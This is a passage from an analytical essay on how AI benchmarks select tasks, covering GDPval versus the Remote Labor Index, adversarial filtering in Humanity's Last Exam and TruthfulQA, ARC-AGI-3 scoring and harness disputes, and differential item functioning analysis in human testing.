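The kind of work is the most likely explanation. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for design, video, audio and 3D models. The few projects that agents completed at release fit this explanation, since they were mainly audio and image work, report writing, and code for interactive charts. Excluding content writing lowered the Remote Labor Index score further. If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and the best agent had completed 60 percent of the writing projects, its overall score would have been 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 60, or about 8 percent instead of 2.5. Leaving writing out is defensible for tracking progress on what AI can't yet do, but not for estimating how much remote work AI can do.

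Length alone can't account for the gap between models' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks took professionals about 7 hours on average, against 29 for the Remote Labor Index projects, and models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by the hours they had taken a human, success rose slightly with length, if anything. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This complicates any measure that uses human time to represent difficulty, as the evaluator METR's time horizon does.

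GDPval was in one respect the stricter of the two, so a stricter standard of judging doesn't explain the gap. A model loses on GDPval whenever the judge prefers the human's product, even if the model's would have done the job. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate products with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the product was acceptable but weaker, and only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost at most about 61 percent of its comparisons, so fewer than one in five of its products were unfit for use. Judging the products by whether a reasonable client would accept them would therefore have raised GDPval's scores and widened the gap.

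The Remote Labor Index's judges could have failed good work by mistake. They took 11 minutes on average, while a GDPval comparison took over an hour. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time. The team rechecked every success but checked only 50 randomly chosen comparisons for wrongful failures. It found none, but the rate of wrongful failures could still be as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the headline score. Even an error that large would leave the agents far below 47.6 percent.

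The agents' working conditions probably mattered more. In the first round, agents in Scale AI's computer-use set-up had a default limit of one hour per project, and Brand and Burnham suspected that the software provided was limiting them. The organisers later extended the time and installed more programs, yet Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4 percent. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor when needed, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The rise from 4 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. Running an older model under the new conditions would help separate the two effects.

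GDPval's tasks are also unusually well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. This is a good reason not to treat GDPval scores as a measure of readiness for a whole job, which includes finding out what to do. But the Remote Labor Index also gives the agent everything it needs, so how well the tasks are specified probably doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

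The cleanest test would give one model the same tools and time on both sets of tasks, have the same judges apply one standard, and compare results within each type of product, such as spreadsheets. If the gap mostly disappeared within each type, the mix of work was the cause.

### Automatic scoring as a filter

Human judging is slow and expensive, so evaluators prefer tasks that a program can mark, such as a sum with one right answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Developers prefer the same tasks for training because they can let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that a program marks correct. This training works best where correctness is easy to check, so an evaluator who keeps only such tasks unintentionally selects the kind of work on which models have had the most effective practice. The score may be accurate for those tasks but too high for the work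 they are supposed to represent.

Human judging can also filter tasks, sometimes in the opposite direction. The Remote Labor Index required that evaluators be able to view the product in a browser. This rule favoured visual work and excluded back-end programming, which models handle comparatively well.

Using an AI judge lets an evaluation include many of the tasks that a simple program can't mark, but not all of them. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval can't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that need internet access or programming languages other than Python. It agrees with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time.

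The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human success rate of 3.3 percent on four earlier agents. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, while human judges scored them at 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models almost correctly. The judge was weak because judging this work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that it was crude and untextured.

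Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks made of checkable tasks will overstate progress on other tasks more each year. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) offers some support. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. But one employer's work is also a convenient sample, chosen because the evaluators know it well.

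The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against them. No answer key exists for a floor plan or an advertisement, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found broad, continuous improvement. Its data came from experienced workers, who made more than 60,000 evaluations covering over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET. The study included only text-based tasks that language models can address, so a sudden gain in some other kind of work, such as operating 3D software, would not appear in its data.

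Part of the disagreement may be about what "open-ended" means. A logo is hard to mark automatically, but the freelancer has a brief describing what to deliver, and there is a finished example to compare the logo with. There is no such brief or example for deciding which project is worth doing. AI could therefore improve quickly at specified work that is hard to mark, yet slowly at work that nobody has specified. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes much unspecified work.

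### Whether economic benchmarks measure something of their own

Drawing tasks from paid work doesn't guarantee that the score measures anything a general test would miss. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) checked this on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval, two tests of agents that use tools in conversation, and one test of work at a computer's command line. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis.

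In one test, Zhu used factor analysis to check whether economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If economic benchmarks measured a distinct ability, they should share a factor of their own, but they didn't. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more than random data of the same size would, and just one passed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share. It also followed the models' release dates closely, so much of the leaderboard's ranking reflects how new a model is. Even after Zhu adjusted for release date, only one factor passed.

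In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the remaining eleven, once using their plain average and once using three factors. For the four economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77 percent of the variation and the three factors for 81 percent. The factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. Three of the four showed a clear gain individually.

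The economic benchmarks are not distinct by the structural test, but the predictive test shows that a single general score misses something about them. Zhu treats this disagreement as the main finding and recommends that benchmark builders report both tests. The two results are compatible, because the information lost in a single average need not reflect an economic ability. Consistent with this, the eight non-economic benchmarks gained slightly more from the three factors, 0.048 on average. The predictive result is also fragile, since it held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The other three economic benchmarks also stayed among the predictors each time, so the test can't show whether the group as a whole adds anything.

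Correlations of this kind reflect how models compare with each other, not how well any of them performs. Two benchmarks could rank every model identically even if the best model scored 74 percent on the first and 4 percent on the second. Even if all economic benchmarks measured one general ability, the choice of task population would still determine whether the headline result was near parity or near failure.

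### Questions to answer before collecting items

An evaluator can settle much of this in advance by writing down answers to a few questions, before seeing how any model performs.

1. What work should the score stand for, and which tempting conclusions would go beyond it? "Digital tasks in well-paid, mostly digital occupations" is a less exciting label than GDP, but it is closer to what GDPval covers.
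2. What list will the items come from, and what is missing from it? If there is no list, how will the evaluator find tasks that neither they nor their colleagues would think of?
3. How much of the population does each exclusion remove, and are models likely to do better or worse than average on that part? The direction is often easy to guess even when the size isn't.
4. Does any exclusion depend on what current models can or can't do? Such a rule goes out of date with the next model. Prunty and colleagues suggest describing tasks by the demands they make on whoever does them, such as memory or spatial understanding, which change far more slowly.
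5. Who chooses the individual items, and what might steer them towards some tasks over others? Payment, confidentiality and the effort of writing a task up can all matter.
6. Which tasks would stay in if marking were free? If the evaluator can't afford to mark them all, a small random sample judged by people would at least show how far the cheap tasks differ from the rest.
7. What tools, time and money will each model get, and will older models have another attempt when those change?
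8. What score does the evaluator expect, and will they check surprising and unsurprising results equally hard?

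## Keeping only items that current models fail

The Remote Labor Index excluded writing projects because AI could already do many of them. Other benchmark designers apply the same idea to individual questions, a practice called adversarial filtering. They have one or more existing AI models try every candidate question and discard the ones the models get right. They send the rest to human reviewers, because bad wording can also make a model fail. In a common variant, question writers test each question on the models as they write it and can keep changing it until the models fail.

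There are good reasons to keep only the questions that current models fail. A question that every model gets right can't show which model is better, and by early 2025 the leading models were answering over 90 percent of MMLU questions correctly. A filtered test leaves room for later models to improve. Filtering also saves money, because experts need to check only the questions that remain.

### What the filter does to a score

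Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. Model A always solves 400 of them, solves another 400 half the time and never solves the last 200, so its accuracy is 60 percent. The designer runs A once and keeps only the questions it fails.

| Questions | In the pool | Kept after one run | Expected right on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always solves | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A solves half the time | 400 | 200 | 100 |
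| A never solves | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

On the second run A gets about 100 of the 400 kept questions right, or 25 percent. The score is this low because the designer removed every question A reliably gets right, not because A has become any worse.

Model B is as able as A, but its failures are independent of A's, so the filter leaves its score at about 60 percent. A leaderboard based on the filtered test would put B 35 points ahead of A, even though the two tie on the full test.

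A third model, C, finds exactly the same questions hard as A does, so it also scores about 25 percent, even though the designer never used it to screen questions. A model loses points for resembling the screening model. Most real models probably fall somewhere between B and C, because they are trained on much the same text.

Filtering can also make progress look faster. Suppose A's successor always solves the 400 questions that A solved half the time. Its score rises from 60 to 80 percent on the full pool, but doubles from 25 to 50 percent on the filtered test.

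### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built the Remote Labor Index, used a screen of this kind for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert academic knowledge (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Before submitting a question, an expert had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two further OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

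Authors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then cut these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. (A wrong answer key also helps a question past such a screen, because a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong.)

These were the scores in early 2025:

| Model | Part of the screen? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
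| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues state that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the screened models' correct answers to chance variation between runs, as with A's 25 percent, and chose not to filter again. But bad luck on the first run can't explain much of the difficulty. Even if all of o1's 8 percent came from questions it solves half the time, those questions would make up only 16 percent of the test.

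There is little sign that the screen distorted the ranking. Grok 2 wasn't used in the screen and still did no better than most of the models that were, so the questions were hard for models in general. o3-mini, which also wasn't used, did much better than o1, but it was newer too. Without unfiltered questions for comparison, nobody can tell how much of its lead came from ability and how much from being left out of the screen.

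The comparison with people is weaker, because questions were included only if one expert knew the answer and the models didn't. Phan and colleagues write that the scores show a significant gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but a test of questions that some model could answer and a panel of experts couldn't would show a large gap in the models' favor.

The share of attempts that got through, about 19 percent, may be more informative than the scores, because the filter doesn't force it to be low or high. Specialists who were trying to defeat the best models of the time usually failed. The figure is rough because authors could try several versions of one question.

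Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (February 2026) lists Grok-4, a mid-2025 model, at about 25.4 percent. That figure is too old to indicate what late-2026 models can do.

### TruthfulQA and the large models that did worse

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, reported that larger language models were less truthful than smaller ones, although larger models did better on most other tests. Their 817 questions invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. They attributed the result to larger models being better at imitating human writing, including its mistakes.

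They had also filtered some of the questions against the largest GPT-3, and this filtering alone could produce the same result. They wrote questions, tried them on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Because they published scores for the whole test and for the unfiltered part, we can calculate the scores for the filtered part. Scores run from 0 to 1.

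| GPT-3 size (parameters) | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The score fell by 0.12 from the smallest model to the largest on all questions, and by 0.09 on the unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore accounts for a little over a fifth of the fall. Filtering matters more for the claim that the largest model was the worst, because on the unfiltered questions that model did slightly better than the next largest, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

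The unfiltered questions aren't fully independent of the filter either, since Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what fooled the largest GPT-3. But two other results suggest that the effect was real. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, also became less truthful with size, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

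The definition of truthfulness also contributed, because "No comment" counted as truthful and small models more often gave uninformative answers. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 18 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the smallest.

The pattern changed when Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, some of which were trained to follow instructions or be honest. Among the largest of these models, scores rose with size again.

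### Whether filtered tests rank models fairly

Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four existing tests of language understanding and filtered each one 18 times, using a different model each time. Then they ranked all 18 models on every filtered version.

The filter trained many simple classifiers on the screening model's internal representations of the items, using a random part of the data for each classifier. It then removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few items were left to remove.

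Filtering items with stronger models produced tests that were harder for all models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, while guessing would score about 33 percent.

The rankings depended on which model did the filtering. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a model and then ranked that same model on it, nearly every model fell several places and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. Some of the other changes in ranking may be noise, because a few lucky guesses can change the order when all the scores are close to chance. On the two tests where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

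The filter also tended to keep disputed items. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each item, and the stronger the screening model, the less those people agreed about the items that remained. A model could therefore score higher by matching the majority label on questions that have no clear answer.

These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the size of the effects may be different in current models. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. They also suggest screening items with several different models, as Humanity's Last Exam later did. That would probably spread the disadvantage more evenly across models, but it wouldn't fix the bias towards disputed items.

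Another remedy is to keep a random sample of the rejected questions and report scores on that sample too. In the example above, A gets 25 percent on the 400 questions the designer kept and would get about 83 percent on the 600 rejected ones. Weighting the two scores by the number of questions in each group gives 10 + 50 = 60 percent, A's true accuracy.

### ARC-AGI and the choice of tasks that people find easy

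ARC-AGI's designers select in the other direction, looking for tasks that people can do without training but AI can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but takes people about ten times as long. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

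*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation that runs the tests selected its games. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. Designers reworked games that fell short. They also checked that a program moving at random would almost never win. The paper describes no rule for dropping a game because a leading model solved it. The designers' expectations about AI shaped their choice of which abilities to test and their decision to replace a version that models had mastered.

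Two people in ten is a low threshold for calling a game "easy for humans." A game that only a tenth of the public could solve would still pass this check by luck about 26 percent of the time. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this argument about the previous version, whose leaderboard listed people at 100 percent. According to the post, the designers' own technical paper implied about 53 percent.

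The foundation has since published its human results for the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. These games are easier than the private ones that count for the official score. The claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means only that at least two people solved each game.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts success

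Models get a score based on how few actions they need, compared with people. For each level they complete,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for that level. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

These choices can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose one agent wins a five-level game but takes three times as many actions as the human baseline on every level, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels but never gets past the fourth.

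| Scoring rule | Wins slowly | Efficient, but stops after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed, with the official weights | 100% | 40% |
| Efficiency, not squared | 33% | 40% |
| Efficiency squared (the official rule) | 11% | 40% |

At launch, the foundation announced that people could solve 100 percent of the games and that the best AI models scored below 1 percent. Critics, including the technology news site The Decoder, objected that the two figures weren't on the same scale. The human figure reflected whether anyone had finished a game, while the AI figure reflected squared efficiency relative to the second-best of about ten players.

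The designers answer that they define intelligence as efficiency. A program that tries everything until something works hasn't understood the game, and squaring keeps it from earning much credit. The rule also favours AI in one respect, because only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player on each level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15. It explained that an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. The median still excludes everyone who failed the level. If four people complete it, ARC Prize uses the third-fastest. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

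Squaring exaggerated the gap at launch, but counting completed levels would also have shown a large one. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so under the April rules every completed level earns at least 4 percent of its weight. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Under those rules, a model with that score can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

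### From under 1 percent to 100

Much of the later dispute was about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. The foundation bans harnesses made for its games from the official leaderboard, because scores achieved with them partly reflect the skill of whoever built the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game with a harness that researchers had developed on other public games, but stayed at 0 on another.

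A plain harness can also lower a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this had happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The official set-up discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and OpenAI tripled the score by keeping that reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses a long history. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general settings available to all customers but acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones.

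According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

By then the scores were rising fast anyway. The best had been 30.2 percent in July, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores for models tested in October and November:

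| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent with the harness that preserves reasoning. The winner of the foundation's separate competition, which requires entrants to publish systems that run offline, scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

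The comparison with people now misleads in the opposite direction. Most human attempts at the easier public games failed, but a reader who sees people and GPT-6.2 both at 100 percent may think they are level.

### When the gap is what the test measures

ARC-AGI's designers openly look for tasks AI is bad at. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. They say the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. They call the gap a moving target, so they expect to write new versions as AI improves.

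This is a legitimate definition, and the designers state it openly. If untrained people can learn a game in ten minutes and the best models can't, then the models lack something that people have, however long the designers had to search for the game. The selection also produced a useful test. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Fable 5.2 are two points apart on ARC-AGI-1 and 95 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

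But a low score on such a test can't show how large the gap is. Measuring the gap would require knowing what share of the things people learn easily are still beyond AI, and the designers sampled only from the things they expected AI to fail at. AI could have scored below 1 percent in March 2026 because it lacked most of what people can learn, or because it lacked one or two abilities that every game happened to need. The rise to 99.9 percent within six months fits the second explanation better, especially since a change in what the model could remember raised the score by 37 points.

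For the same reason, a low opening score on the next version would be weak evidence about AI in general. How long each version lasts is more informative, because the designers can't choose that. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. A model passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after about six months.

Those times partly reflect how hard developers worked on the tests. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of tasks resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

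## Testing whether an item favours one group of test-takers

ARC-AGI's designers looked for tasks that favour people over AI. Most test builders, by contrast, look for items that favour one group so that they can repair them or leave them out. Their main tool is differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. An item shows DIF when people of about equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right.

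Testing whether an item favours one group requires comparing test-takers who are about equally able, but the Golden Rule settlement used raw gaps in success rates. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the raw gap "impact" and reserve the term DIF (differential item functioning) for the gap that remains between comparable people.

### How the analysis works

The analyst picks a reference group, usually the majority, and a focal group, which the item might put at a disadvantage. The analyst sorts everyone by total score, which stands in for ability, and compares the two groups' success on the item within each score level. Combining these comparisons across levels gives one figure for the item. If the figure is large, subject experts read the item and look for a cause.

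A common way of pooling comes from medicine. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. At each score level, let A and B be the numbers of people in the reference group who got the item right and wrong, C and D the same for the focal group, and N everyone at that level. The pooled odds ratio is

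α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

with both sums running over the score levels. A value of 1 means that matched members of the two groups have the same odds of success, and a value above 1 means that the item favours the reference group.

Suppose that 100 people from each group have low total scores and 100 from each have high ones.

| Score level | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong | A × D / N | B × C / N |
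|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 25 / 75 | 15 | 7.5 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum | | | 27 | 14.5 |

The pooled odds ratio is 27 / 14.5, or about 1.86. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35, which gives about −1.46 here. On this scale, zero means no difference, and a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group.

ETS then sorts items into three categories. Category A (negligible) holds items whose value is less than 1 in size or not statistically distinguishable from zero. An item is in category C (large) if its value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. Everything else is in category B (moderate). The item in the example has a Mantel-Haenszel test statistic of about 7.0, well above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so it belongs in B. SAT builders prefer A items, may use B items and try to avoid C items, according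 to Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*

The category also depends on how many people took the test. If the success rates stay the same but each group has 20 people at each level, the test statistic falls to about 1.0 and the item moves to category A. An A can therefore mean that the item is fair or that too few people answered it.

A raw comparison of the two groups on the same item can be badly misleading. Suppose 80 percent of the focal group have high total scores but only 20 percent of the reference group do. Overall, 61 percent of the focal group and 48 percent of the reference group get the item right. The item appears to favour the focal group, although the focal group is less likely than the reference group to get it right among both high scorers and low scorers.

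Pooling can hide a difference too. If an item favours the reference group among weak test-takers and the focal group among strong ones, the two effects may cancel. Analysts who suspect this can use logistic regression instead:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The coefficient β₂ captures a gap that is the same at every score, and β₃ captures a gap that changes with the score.

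### From a flagged item to an unfair one

A flag means that something besides the total score affects success on the item, but not necessarily that the item is unfair. In *Checking Equity*, Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017) describe a question about childhood illnesses on a Czech medical school's admission test. Women did better on it than men with the same overall score, probably because they spent more time with children. The faculty kept the question, since doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. By contrast, a mathematics question about how much to tip a waiter can mislead a student who is able to work out the percentage but is still learning English and knows "tip" only as the end of something.

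Many flagged items have no such simple explanation. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 American school test questions. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), they report that many of the words that predicted DIF came from minor topics the test was supposed to cover. They suggest that this may be why expert reviews of flagged items are so often inconclusive.

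Some items are also flagged by chance. A significance test at the 5 percent level will flag about five of every 100 fair items. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when an analysis flags only about that many, a good share of them may be false alarms. Requiring a minimum effect size, as ETS does, reduces false alarms but also misses some real cases.

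### When the other items share the bias

The analyst matches test-takers by their total score on the same test that contains the item. If every item is unfair to the focal group in the same way, the group's total scores are also too low. The analyst then matches each member of the focal group with a less able member of the reference group, the two perform alike, and every item looks fair.

When most of a test's items are biased, matching on the total score can lead an analyst to flag the fair items instead. Take a 20-item test that fits the Rasch model except that unfamiliar wording makes 15 items 0.8 units harder for the focal group, while the other five are fair. The average handicap is 15 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.6 units, and matching subtracts roughly that much from every item's measured difference. The biased items then look 0.2 units too hard for the focal group, and the fair ones look 0.6 units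 too easy. On the ETS scale these are about −0.5 and +1.4, so the analyst would pass all 15 biased items and flag the five fair ones.

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds items that favour one group more than the rest of the test does, but it can't show whether the rest of the test is sound.

Analysts often try to fix this through purification, which means removing the flagged items from the matching score and running the analysis again. This works well enough when only a few items are biased, but in the example it would remove the five fair items and match people on the biased ones alone. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* tested ATFIND, a program meant to pick a trustworthy set of matching items, and found it less than effective.

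Evidence from outside the test is better, but comparing correlations can miss bias. *Biased test items and differential validity* models two groups of identical ability who take a profoundly biased test. The correlation between test scores and later performance was almost the same in both groups, and an ordinary study would have been barely more likely to detect the difference than to find one where none existed. This can happen because taking five points off everyone in a group doesn't change any correlation within that group. Comparing each group's later performance with what its scores predict is more revealing. If a test understates a group's ability, its members should do better than predicted.

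### How much a flagged item changes the total

One item with moderate DIF has little effect on total scores in a long test. In the worked example, the focal group's success rate on the item is on average 12.5 percentage points lower than that of matched people, which lowers its members' expected score by an eighth of a mark. Eight such items would lower it by one mark, though items that favour the focal group would offset some of that. One mark can still matter to someone just below the pass mark.

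Dropping such items doesn't reliably improve a test. Huysamen, a South African psychologist, points out that DIF analysis takes no account of how scores relate to later performance, so removing the flagged items need not make the test's predictions more accurate or fairer. It can also narrow the test's content. If the Czech medical school had dropped its question on childhood illnesses, men and women might have scored more alike, but the test would have covered less of what doctors need to know.

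### The argument over easy and hard SAT questions

In 2003 Roy Freedle, of ETS, argued in the *Harvard Educational Review* that the SAT's verbal section was biased against Black students. His evidence, as Inside Higher Ed summarises it, was that DIF values showed white students doing better than Black students of matching proficiency on some of the easier questions, and worse on some of the hardest. Freedle's explanation was that easy questions use everyday expressions of the white majority, which white students pick up at home, while everyone has to learn the rare words in hard questions. He proposed an additional score, the R-score, based on the harder half of the questions.

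Dorans, also at ETS, replied that Freedle had miscalculated by working out success rates only among the students who answered each question. Dorans showed the effect with two equally able groups and two questions, an early one that 80 percent of each group get right and a late one that 40 percent get right. One group answers everything, but half of the other group never reach the late question. Leaving those students out doubles the second group's success rate on the late question to 80 percent and raises its average from 60 to 80 percent, although the two groups have the same number of right answers. When Dorans counted everyone, the large differences that Freedle had used to justify the R-score shrank greatly. The R-score would also have been less reliable for Black students, with a reliability of 0.83 for the hard half of the test against 0.89 for the easy half.

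Maria Santelices and Mark Wilson re-examined the question in 2010 at the request of the University of California. Using more recent SATs taken by Californian students, they again found that differential item functioning (DIF) was related to item difficulty on the verbal section. They found no such relationship in mathematics or for Latino students. They concluded that the SAT "favors one ethnic group over another."

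Dorans objected that their main result was unstable. Two groups of students had taken the same 1999 questions in different section orders, and the correlation between DIF and difficulty was −0.41 in one group and −0.14 in the other. Their data included only about 900 Black students who had taken the 1999 test. Dorans repeated the analysis on a national sample of 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students and found a correlation of −0.18. For the 1994 edition it was −0.02.

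The choice of −0.18 is open to criticism. That correlation uses the questions' difficulty for Black students, whereas Santelices and Wilson used their difficulty for all students. Dorans also reports a correlation of −0.29 for all students in the national sample. With 78 questions, −0.29 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but −0.18 isn't. Dorans accuses Santelices and Wilson of confirmation bias and may well be right, but both sides emphasised the figure that suited them.

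Dorans has the better evidence on the size of the effect. On the 1999 edition, the success rates of matched Black and white students never differed by more than 9 percentage points on any question. Of the 468 verbal questions on six SAT forms that year, 452 were in category A, 15 in B and one in C, and the one in C favoured Black students. Small differences are expected here, because ETS had already screened the questions for DIF. Dorans did not deny that DIF and difficulty are correlated, which an earlier ETS study had documented. He offers a more mundane explanation than Freedle's, that very hard questions measure lower-scoring students less reliably.

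The correlation couldn't have settled the argument anyway. DIF values on a test average about zero, because the matching score comes from the same questions. A negative correlation would therefore appear whether the easy questions were unfair to Black students or the hard ones were unfair to white students. To judge how colleges use the scores, Dorans would look at later grades instead. Black students' college grades tend to be lower than their SAT scores predict, which is the opposite of what Freedle's argument would suggest, unless the grades are also biased.

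### Students and chatbots on the same tests

The method can also compare people with chatbots. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) made students the reference group and chatbots the focal group. They wanted to help teachers write tests for students who can ask a chatbot.

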